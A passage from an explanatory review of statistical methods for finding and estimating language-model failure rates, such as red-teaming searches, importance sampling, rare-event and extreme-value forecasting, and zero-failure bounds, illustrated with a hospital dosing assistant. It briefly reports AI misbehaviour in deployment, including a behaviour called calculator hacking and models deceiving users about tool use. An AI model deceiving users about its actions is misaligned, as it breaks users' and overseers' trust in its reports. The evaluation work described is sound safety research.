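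The map keeps only the worst request found in each cell, so it shows where repeated testing can find a failure, not how often ordinary requests fail there. On Llama 3 8B, the search made an average of 38 tests for each cell it filled. If only 5% of the requests in a cell led to harmful answers, 38 tests would still have an 86% chance of finding at least one of them, and the cell would count as failing.

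How many cells count as failing also depends on the cutoff. GPT-5 Mini's cells had an average score of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.50, just under the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.4, at least 70% of its tested cells would have counted as failing. Munshi and colleagues interpret the maximum of 0.50 as evidence of strong safety training, which is plausible, but people would have to read some of the answers to know whether those scoring 0.47 are harmful.

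A hospital could build a similar grid with scales that matter for its work, such as a child's age and kidney function. Storing every result in each cell, rather than only the worst one, would probably be better because the hospital could then calculate a failure rate.

### Are the regions real?

Any clustering method or grid will divide failing inputs into regions, even if those regions don't reflect real weaknesses in the target model. A region that does reflect a real weakness should still appear when testers change the method they used to find it.

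Huang and colleagues varied two settings of the clustering algorithm, including the minimum size of a cluster. They took every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings and counted how often the pair stayed together under the others. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the model. They describe the clusters as largely stable, although at 55% a typical pair would be apart almost as often as together. They used the same embedding model throughout, and another might group the failures differently, particularly those that depend on a number or a negation.

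Changing the question-writing model had a larger effect. PROBELLM found six clusters of failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 11 when Llama 3.3 70B did, and the average error rate rose from 31% to 56%. Llama is the weaker writer, so it may have supplied more wrong answers to its own questions, and some of the extra clusters may consist of its mistakes rather than Gemini's. Five people checked a sample of PROBELLM's questions and judged about 94% of the supplied answers correct.

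The grid maps also depend on how inputs are searched for and scored. On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR found 73 failing cells, half as many as the grid search, although it reached far more of the grid. At least 73 of the cells that failed under the grid search were therefore empty or appeared safe under PAIR. When Munshi and colleagues replaced their judges' scores with a standard classifier of toxic language, the number of failing cells fell from 370 to 288 for Llama 3 8B and from 146 to 103 for GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier tends to miss harmful content written in a neutral or technical tone, such as misinformation.

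Repeating the same search can produce a different map. In shorter tests of five other models, with three runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 85 failing cells with a standard deviation of about 1, while Llama 4 Maverick averaged 128 with a standard deviation of 84.

The two axes that Munshi and colleagues chose describe how a user asks, not what the user asks for, so a request about fraud and one about violence can share a cell. Nobody tried other axes. Each cell covers only 0.04 on a scale that a language model scores, so a slightly different rating would move a request into the next cell. A pattern over many cells is therefore better evidence than the colour of any one of them.

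The same five people looked at sets of five failures found by PROBELLM, four from one cluster and one from another, and picked out the odd one 93% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. They also rated the clusters' written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy, detail and usefulness. These results show that the failures in a cluster resemble one another, but not that the target model usually fails on such questions, because the clusters contain only failures. If the model answered 95 out of 100 similar questions correctly, the five it got wrong could still form a neat cluster.

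Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that local search will confirm a region, but their standard for confirmation is low. They assume that similar questions also have some chance of failing, and they count the region as confirmed when one of those questions fails. If the failure rate were only 10%, a set of 20 similar questions would have an 88% chance of containing a failure. The scattered failures in the exam by Kelly and colleagues are a reason to require more than one additional failure.

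The best way to check a region is to write new questions from its description and see how many fail. Kampmann and colleagues did this for programs, using Alhazen's trees to produce new failing inputs. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Munshi and colleagues report such a test. For the dosing assistant, someone who had not seen the original failures could write 100 questions about children with kidney disease and 100 about similar children with healthy kidneys. If the assistant failed on 40 of the first set and 10 of the second, the region would be real and its edge roughly in the right place. If it failed on 12 of the first and 10 of the second, the original cluster would probably be a product of the search.

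### Recognising a new question

A hospital can act on a region only if it can tell that a new request belongs to it before anyone knows whether the answer is wrong. PROBELLM's embeddings cannot be used for this because they include a description of the error, which GPT-5.2 can write only after seeing both the target model's answer and the correct one. ProEval does not have this problem when it predicts failures from the text of the question. A hospital that used PROBELLM would need a person or another model to decide whether each request matched the written description of a region.

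A decision tree is easier to apply because it uses only features of the input. Kampmann and colleagues suggest using Alhazen's trees to divert risky inputs before they reach a program. But the trees' 92% accuracy comes from test sets in which half the inputs failed. If only 2% of inputs failed and the trees' average performance stayed the same, roughly 28% of their warnings would be correct. That might be acceptable if a warning only prompted a pharmacist to glance at the answer.

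The features also have to be available when the request arrives. "A child with reduced kidney function" is a workable description if the assistant can read the patient's record. If it sees only the nurse's question, and the question doesn't mention the child's kidneys, the request will look like any other about a child's dose. The hospital could widen the region to cover all questions about children. In the earlier example, this would increase the region's share of requests from 5% to 20% and reduce its failure rate from 40% to 17.5%, but the region would include the questions in which the nurse left out the kidney disease.

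## How failure rates are estimated, even when no failure was seen

The search that finds a failure region does not show how often a hospital's assistant fails there. Suppose a search tries 80 questions that give a child's weight in pounds, and the assistant fails on 60 of them, a discovery rate of 75%. A pharmacist who has not seen those failures then writes 200 new questions of the same kind, and the assistant fails on 12. The better estimate of the region's failure rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably consistent with the result) of roughly 3% to 10%.

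### Why fresh inputs give a better estimate

The search's failure rate is higher mainly because it selected questions the assistant was likely to get wrong. Luck can raise the rate further. Suppose the assistant has a 5% chance of failing each of 1,000 questions on any run. Running each question once produces about 50 failures, and if the search keeps only those, it will seem to have found questions the assistant always gets wrong. On a second run, the assistant will fail only two or three of them. Rerunning the failed questions therefore corrects for luck, but correcting for the selection requires fresh questions that the search didn't choose.

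*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a search for failing inputs may find behaviour too rare to come up in practice, and may miss other behaviour because it covers the wrong kinds of input.

The best fresh inputs are real requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A judge model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. They used the share of replies with each kind to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in that way after release.

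Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The researchers also tried to predict the changes from prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, while the collected prompts did so in 54%, hardly better than chance. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though it was more accurate for eight of the 11 whose rates changed substantially.

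The worst forecast was for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error from using older conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5. A hospital that tests its assistant on last month's questions should therefore make sure the assistant can look up patient records during the test as it does on the ward.

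### Running the same prompt many times

Testing on fresh inputs estimates the average failure rate for a region of inputs, but it does not show which questions carry a small risk of failure on every run. A prompt that fails on 1% of runs has a 95% chance of passing five runs in a row and a 22% chance of passing 150.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrowed an idea from electronics, where engineers stress a component to make its faults appear sooner. Broadwater ran about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, up to 100 times each on four models. For every model, more prompts produced at least one failure in this test than when each prompt was run three times. The estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference to the failure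 rates of three models, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% to 3%.

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of requests, but it depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Broadwater compared two of the models under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3n, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5,361 | 1,262 |
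| Also answers that should have been refusals | 19,504 | 1,715 |
| Also gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 |

Gemma looks four times worse than GPT-OSS under the first definition, 11 times worse under the second and 2.5 times worse under the third. The failure rates also apply only to requests like those in the benchmark, which are designed to test safety, so a hospital could not estimate its total failures by multiplying these rates by the number of questions its nurses ask.

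Running every prompt 100 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, looked for a way to choose which prompts to run that many times. They ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts on two small models, first five times each and then separately 150 times each. The average failure rate barely changed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 7.50% with five runs and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled, from 771 to 1,554, which shows that five runs can be enough to estimate the average while missing many of the prompts that sometimes fail.

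Qwen passed all of the first five runs on 4,923 prompts, but failed at least once on 790 of them in the longer test. Gemma 3n failed on 214 of 5,610 such prompts. The researchers trained a predictor on the results of the first five runs, using the prompts' wording and embeddings, and ranked the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random tenth. For Qwen, ranking prompts only by their similarity to ones that had already failed did almost as well, finding 2.4 times as many later failures as chance, compared with 2.5 times for the full predictor.

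About three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures still fall outside the top tenth of the ranking, so a low rank does not mean a prompt is safe. Some of the hidden failures may also be false alarms, because one flagged answer in 150 was enough to count as one, and the judge model agreed with a human reviewer on only 80% of 200 answers.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, even 10,000 runs will show only one failure on average, which is too few for a reliable estimate. Importance sampling needs fewer runs. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then counts each failure for less than one to make up for it:

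estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ k) × the sum, over k answers, of F × t ÷ a

Here F is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it is not, t is the probability that the target model would write exactly that answer, and a is the probability that the altered model would.

Suppose the target model gives a particular wrong dose once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives it in half of its runs. Each wrong dose from the altered model then counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 1,000 runs, the altered model gives about 500 wrong doses, so the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001, the correct rate. This works for any mixture of answers. If the target model writes an answer with probability t and the altered model writes it with probability a, each occurrence counts as t ÷ a, so the answer contributes a × t ÷ a = t on average. However, the altered model must be able to write every failing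 answer that the target model can.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made the altered model by steering. They measured the average difference in a model's internal activity between safe and unsafe examples, then added that difference to the activity as the model wrote. To keep the altered model close to the original, they could blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. An automatic search chose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

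Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Importance sampling matched the rates from those 10,000 runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

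Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. When asked a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer. For the most dangerous rewording, the estimate rose to 19%. A precise failure rate for one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to the rates for similar prompts, and a tester with a limited budget will usually learn more by testing many wordings than by measuring one very precisely.

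The weights, t ÷ a, can also become unstable. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If the target model gives each of 200 tokens a probability only 5% higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. When the altered model rarely writes a kind of failure that the target model does write, most estimates will be too low and an occasional one will be far too high.

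Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tried to control this problem by retraining the model. Their method pushes the model towards the rare event but penalises drift from the original, and strengthens the penalty when a few answers start to dominate the estimate. They tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true rates they could calculate in other ways. In the tests that were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even including the compute used for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for such events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average. The models were small, and the events, such as certain tokens appearing in the text, were much simpler than a harmful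 medical answer.

### Newer methods for rare failures

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses the original model rather than an altered one. The method starts many answers, pauses them partway, and groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure. It then copies answers in the groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some from the others, while keeping each group's total weight the same.

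Suppose there are 100 half-written answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them look likely to fail. The method makes 50 copies from those two and divides their total weight of 0.02 equally among the copies, so each copy weighs 0.0004. It keeps only 50 answers from the other 98. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The estimate is correct on average however badly the method sorts the answers, but poor sorting makes it vary more. The researchers sort first by the model's internal activity and later by a score for the text.

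They compared the method with Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,024 samples each. For a request about illegal goods that failed 0.25% of the time, the average estimate was off by 26%, compared with 129% for the earlier method. For a request for disinformation that failed 2.6% of the time, the errors were 14% and 31%. The second request did not really need a special method, because 1,024 ordinary samples would contain about 27 failures. These figures were averaged over five repeats, and ordinary sampling averaged the same way would typically be off by about 9% on the second request.

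The method has a clearer advantage when testers change the definition of failure after collecting samples. In tests on a tiny model that writes children's stories, the researchers widened the definition of a toxic story and reused the old samples. Under the widest definition, their method was off by 1% to 14%, while the two methods that had aimed at the original definition were off by about 60%. A hospital could face the same problem if it first counted only wrong doses as failures and later added missing warnings.

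All these methods need access to the inside of the model, which a hospital using a commercial model will not have. *RareTrap*, a method by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and answers. It estimates how often random prompts lead to an extreme answer by breaking one rare event into a series of more common ones:

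probability of the extreme event = probability of step 1 × probability of step 2 given step 1 × …

One test estimated how often random prompts lead Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. Of 1,000 answers to random prompts, the longest tenth had at least 878 tokens. The method made small changes to those prompts to get a new set whose answers all had at least 878 tokens, and the longest tenth of those had at least 1,719. Repeating this step raised the threshold to 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the answers in the final set reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about one in 3,000, from 3,700 answers in total. Ordinary sampling would have produced only about one such answer in 3,700.

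A program creates each random prompt by picking 40 tokens with the help of a small language model, and the results are not questions that anyone would ask. Changing the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B, for example, produced an endless answer to 54.5% of one set of prompts and 0.9% of another. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as a controlled comparison between models rather than as failure rates in deployment.

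| Method | What varies | Access needed | Rarest rate in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt | Internal activity | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Retraining (Yang and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt | Model weights | About 1 in a billion |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Answers to one prompt | Internal activity | About 1 in 80,000 |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Prompts | Answers only | About 1 in 4,000 |

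The last method in the table is the only practical one for a hospital, but it would need realistic questions instead of random strings, and a graded score for how dangerous an answer is. Length works as a graded score because it rises smoothly towards 20,000 tokens, but a dosing error may not develop gradually, since changing one digit can make a safe answer dangerous.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

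Most of the methods in the table deal with one prompt at a time. A deployed assistant receives a huge number of different prompts, and the most dangerous will probably be worse than any in the test set. Jones and colleagues, who mostly work at Anthropic, tried to forecast how much worse using extreme-value theory. Engineers use this branch of statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

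Each prompt has a probability p of producing the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p. For many kinds of data, theory predicts that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

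Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 typically fails once in 10,000 runs, and the most dangerous in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 runs. If p is the failure rate, the values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Applying the same factor again gives 5.18 for 10,000 prompts and 3.89 for 100,000, which correspond to failure rates of about 0.6% and 2.1%. The forecast is therefore that someone among 100,000 users will send a prompt that fails about one time in 50, although no prompt in the test failed more than one time in 1,000.

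The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the researchers forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

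To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller test with actual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were correct in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time. Angell and colleagues later used importance sampling to get better probability estimates, and could use a test set of 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the unseen ones.

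Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure in a whole deployment, which can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. If 100,000 people each send a prompt that fails once in 100,000 runs, the chance that at least one gets a bad answer is 63%.

These forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. If nurses start asking about a drug that came on the market after the hospital ran its tests, the forecasts will not account for those questions. The fitted line also depends on just ten prompts, and the experiments tested forecasts no more than three orders of magnitude ahead.

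### What a clean result shows

Sometimes the assistant passes every test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, testers usually set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, this gives p = 0.99%, so a hospital that sees no failures in 300 independent questions can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit. Here, 95% confidence means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 300 tests at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would depend on what the hospital believed beforehand. If nurses ask 10,000 such questions a month,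 a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 100 failures on average.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two possibilities, that a model's harm rate is some worrying figure and that it is half that figure. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result in the first case divided by the chance in the second:

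likelihood ratio = [(1 − worrying rate) ÷ (1 − half that rate)]ⁿ

The meaning of a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, depends on how rare the harm is. A ratio of 1 means that the result supports both possibilities equally. The last column applies to a tester who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely.

| Worrying rate | Chance of passing all 520 | Chance at half the rate | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the worrying rate |
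|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | falls from 50% to 7% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | falls from 50% to 44% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | falls from 50% to 49% |

A test with no failures is strong evidence for the lower harm rate if the higher rate is 1%, but it is nearly worthless if the higher rate is 0.01%, because a model with either rate would almost certainly pass. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two rates are equally likely before testing, Kaur calculates that the tester needs 915 prompts at 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

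By the same arithmetic, one failure in 520 prompts can be evidence for either the worse model or the better one, depending on the worrying rate. If that rate is 0.01%, the failure is evidence for the worse model. If it is 1%, the worse model should have failed about five times, so a single failure is evidence for the better model.

A search that finds no dangerous failures can be much stronger evidence of safety than a benchmark on which the model makes no errors. Suppose a team of testers would find a dangerous failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the rates were 90% and 85%, the odds would fall by only a third, so testers need to know both rates. A hospital could estimate the first by giving the team an assistant with a known fault. The second is harder to estimate because the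 hospital would need an assistant it already knows is acceptable.

### When the tests are not independent

Both the zero-failure bound and Kaur's calculation assume that each test is independent of the others. Test questions often come from a few templates, so they tend to pass or fail together. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

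Here m is the number of questions in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). If a hospital writes 30 questions and makes ten versions of each, and ρ is 0.1, the 300 tests give about as much information as 158 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%. The adjustment is approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that accounts for the groups directly.

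Running one question repeatedly is an extreme case of testing similar questions. At temperature zero, most prompts will give nearly the same result every time, so running each of 90 prompts 100 times may provide little more information than 90 tests. A hospital that can do 1,000 runs and wants to estimate the failure rate of a region should usually ask 1,000 different questions once each. Repeated runs are more useful for studying particular questions, such as those about the most dangerous drugs. Similar questions may be less of a problem for strong models, because their failures in the exam by Kelly and colleagues were scattered, which suggests a low ρ.

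Some published results lack the information needed for the correction. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2, an early model, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge considered more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response.

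Even independent tests don't measure the failure rate in deployment if the test questions differ from the real ones. A model could pass every test question and fail every question that users ask, if the two sets don't overlap. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user messages and found that the requests in each set were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and the sets may be closer to what attackers send.

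### Regions that nobody has found

A random sample of real requests has an advantage over any search because it includes questions from regions that nobody has thought of. If 300 random requests produce no failures, the 1% bound applies to the total failure rate across all regions, including the unknown ones.

A sample can also show how much of the territory it has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which statisticians developed for problems such as counting species, uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once:

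share of future requests of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds seen once ÷ number of requests sampled

Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 real requests by drug, age band and kidney function, and 40 combinations appear exactly once. About 4% of future requests will then have a combination that is not in the sample. This is because a request picked at random from the sample has a 40 in 1,000 chance of having a combination that none of the other 999 has.

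The method also works for failures. If eight of the failures in those 1,000 requests are each the only one of their kind, about 0.8% of future requests will fail in a way the hospital has not yet seen. This holds only for a random sample of requests, not for failures found by searching for them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for the Good-Turing estimate that holds for any mix of requests. With 95% confidence, the estimate is within about 16 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 independent requests, and within about 1.6 points for 100,000. The typical error is probably smaller because the guarantee covers the worst case, but a hospital should still not give much weight to a difference between 3% and 4% in a small sample.

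In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea from unseen kinds to kinds with too few examples. They add up the shares of all kinds that appear fewer than a chosen number of times, and can weight each kind by the harm an error would do. When they grouped a sample of 275 hospital admissions by the first four characters of the main diagnosis code, about 95% had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times.

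That figure is high mostly because the sample is small and the list of diagnoses is long. A model may also answer correctly about a diagnosis it has rarely encountered. Grouping the diagnoses into broader categories would lower the figure without making the model safer, because the estimate covers only the distinctions that someone has chosen to record.

Reading the answers can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had recorded. Williams and colleagues used an automated audit to look for these in their simulated conversations, and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. The smallest rate they expected to detect was about 0.003%, or three replies in 100,000.

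A hospital is unlikely to have that many conversations to read. In the earlier example, children with kidney disease accounted for 5% of requests and the assistant failed on 40% of them, so a random sample of 300 requests would almost certainly include at least one of those failures. If these children accounted for only one request in 1,000 and the failure rate stayed the same, a sample of 300 would include none of these failures 89% of the time. At 10,000 requests a month, the assistant would still give about four wrong answers for these children each month.

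## How regions are ranked by use and by harm

To rank failure regions by risk, a hospital needs two numbers besides each region's failure rate: the region's share of real requests and the severity of its failures. The invented dosing example gave both, but a real hospital has to work them out.

### Estimating how often each kind of question comes up

The best source for an operational profile is a log of real requests. The hospital sorts the requests into kinds and divides the number of each kind by the total. With a short log, the shares of rare kinds are very uncertain. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, give a formula that replaces the single share with a range:

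lowest share = m ÷ (M + s)

highest share = (m + s) ÷ (M + s)

M is the number of requests in the log, m is the number of the kind in question, and s is the number of imaginary requests used to represent beliefs held before seeing the log. The lowest share assumes that none of the imaginary requests were of this kind, and the highest assumes that all of them were. If s is 2, one request in a log of 20 gives a range of 4.5% to 13.6%, and ten in a log of 200 give 5.0% to 5.9%. The range does not account for chance in which requests were logged. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ten in 200 is wider, about 3% to 9%.

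Before launch, a hospital can run a pilot to estimate how often each kind of question comes up. In a pilot described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians from 14 specialties sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. A sample of that size would miss a kind of question that makes up one in 1,000 requests 40% of the time. For such rare questions, the hospital may have to rely on experts. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, suggests using a range of plausible profiles when nobody can justify precise frequencies. A pharmacist, for example, could give the lowest and highest plausible share of requests instead of a single guess.

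Collecting extra examples of a rare kind of question also helps, but only to estimate how often the model fails on it. If a hospital gathers 100 additional questions about children with kidney disease, it must leave them out when it calculates how often such questions come up.

Privacy rules may prevent the hospital from reading the requests. *Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to compare AI services using only support-case records, such as priority, fault category and response time. These records can show which service causes the most trouble, but not whether a question was about a child's kidneys.

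User feedback is also selective. Nurses report the mistakes they notice, and a wrong dose that looks plausible may draw no complaint. A hospital that relied on complaints could conclude that the region where errors are hardest to notice is the safest.

Finally, the mix of requests changes after launch. Suppose the hospital opens a children's kidney unit, and the share of questions about its patients rises from 5% to 10% while routine adult questions fall from 80% to 75%. The expected harm per request rises from 1.166 to 2.165 units, even though the assistant has not changed. Zhao recommends dating each profile and deciding in advance which changes call for a new one.

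### A range of starting beliefs

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents HIP-LLM, a method that combines an operational profile with test results. The method divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and divides each domain into subdomains. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain, then averages these rates, weighting each by the subdomain's share of use. Results from one subdomain also influence the estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when a subdomain has few tests.

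HIP-LLM is a Bayesian method, so it starts with a belief about the success rate before testing, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. Because people often disagree about the right prior, the method repeats the calculation with many priors and reports the range of answers.

As a simplified example, suppose a hospital's pharmacists expect the assistant to answer 80% to 90% of questions about children with kidney disease correctly, and are as confident as if they had already seen 10 to 50 answers. These expectations are their priors. The hospital then runs 20 tests, and the assistant gets 12 right. Combining the imaginary answers with the real ones gives an estimated failure rate between 19% and 33%. If the assistant instead gets 120 right out of 200, the range narrows to between 34% and 39%. Using a range of priors guards against one person's bad guess, but not against a mistake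 that everyone shares. Here every prior was too optimistic, so both ranges are below the 40% failure rate in the tests.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also show how much the profile can matter. They tested models on yes-or-no questions about short passages (BoolQ) and multiple-choice reading questions from high-school exams (RACE-H). The last two rows show the scores weighted by two possible mixes of use.

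| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| RACE-H | 55.2% | 84.0% |
| 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 87% | 89% |
| 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H | 59% | 85% |

With the second mix, GPT-4o fails about three times as often as with the first, while Claude's results change little. HIP-LLM can also estimate the chance of a run of successes. If tasks are independent, GPT-4o would complete ten in a row 26% of the time with the first mix and 0.5% with the second.

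The mixes are illustrations, and nobody measured them in real use. GPT-4o's RACE-H score is suspiciously low, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% and the researchers elsewhere describe GPT-4o as the more reliable of the two on that test. The arithmetic holds for any model with such uneven scores, but the result is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

In a simulation with a known overall success rate of 58.6%, using the true profile instead of one based on dataset sizes made the estimates slightly more accurate with small samples and slightly less accurate with large ones. The two profiles probably gave overall rates too similar for the simulation to test the difference well.

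### Reliability for a particular user

Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends on who uses it and for what. In the dosing example, the assistant fails on 2% of requests on a ward where staff ask only routine adult questions. It fails on 17.5% on a children's ward where staff ask the two kinds of children's question in the same proportion as across the hospital. The hospital's average of 5.1% doesn't match the rate on either ward. Users may also have different requirements. A doctor may accept a range of doses, while a nurse about to fill a syringe needs one number.

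The number of failure regions that a search finds is a poor measure of risk, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites Adams's study of IBM software, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

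A profile based only on topics can also miss differences in how people ask. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format without changing its meaning shifted the accuracy of an old model, LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points. To estimate the failure rate on a ward, testers need to know how its staff word their questions as well as which drugs they ask about. Zhao's proposals are a research plan, and nobody has yet tested them together.

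Many applications combine several models, and may be more or less reliable than the individual models. Tunctürk and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to such systems and tried it on a program that reads the official hazard codes for chemicals from saved web pages. Three models read each page, and the program reported the codes chosen by majority vote. On substances with more than one code, GPT-5-mini failed in none of 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 30 of 70. None of the models failed on substances with a single code.

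The researchers assumed that 80% of requests would be for substances with several codes. They then estimated that the vote would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting protected the system from its worst model, but was not clearly better than using the best one. The vote actually failed only once in 90 runs, so the estimate was probably pessimistic. The study covered only nine substances, which is too few to settle which arrangement is better.

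The part that combines the answers can fail too:

system failure rate = v + (1 − v) × w

Here v is the chance that the combining step fails, and w is the chance that too many models are wrong for the vote to succeed. If v is 5%, the system fails at least 5% of the time, however good the models are.

### Scales for severity

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. To account for this, a hospital needs a severity scale, and medicine already has several.

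The medication error index from NCC MERP (2022), a US council on medication safety, is a widely used scale of harm with nine categories. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, and B covers errors that never reach the patient. Errors in C and D reach the patient but do no harm. Categories E to H range from temporary harm to harm that requires life support, and I covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

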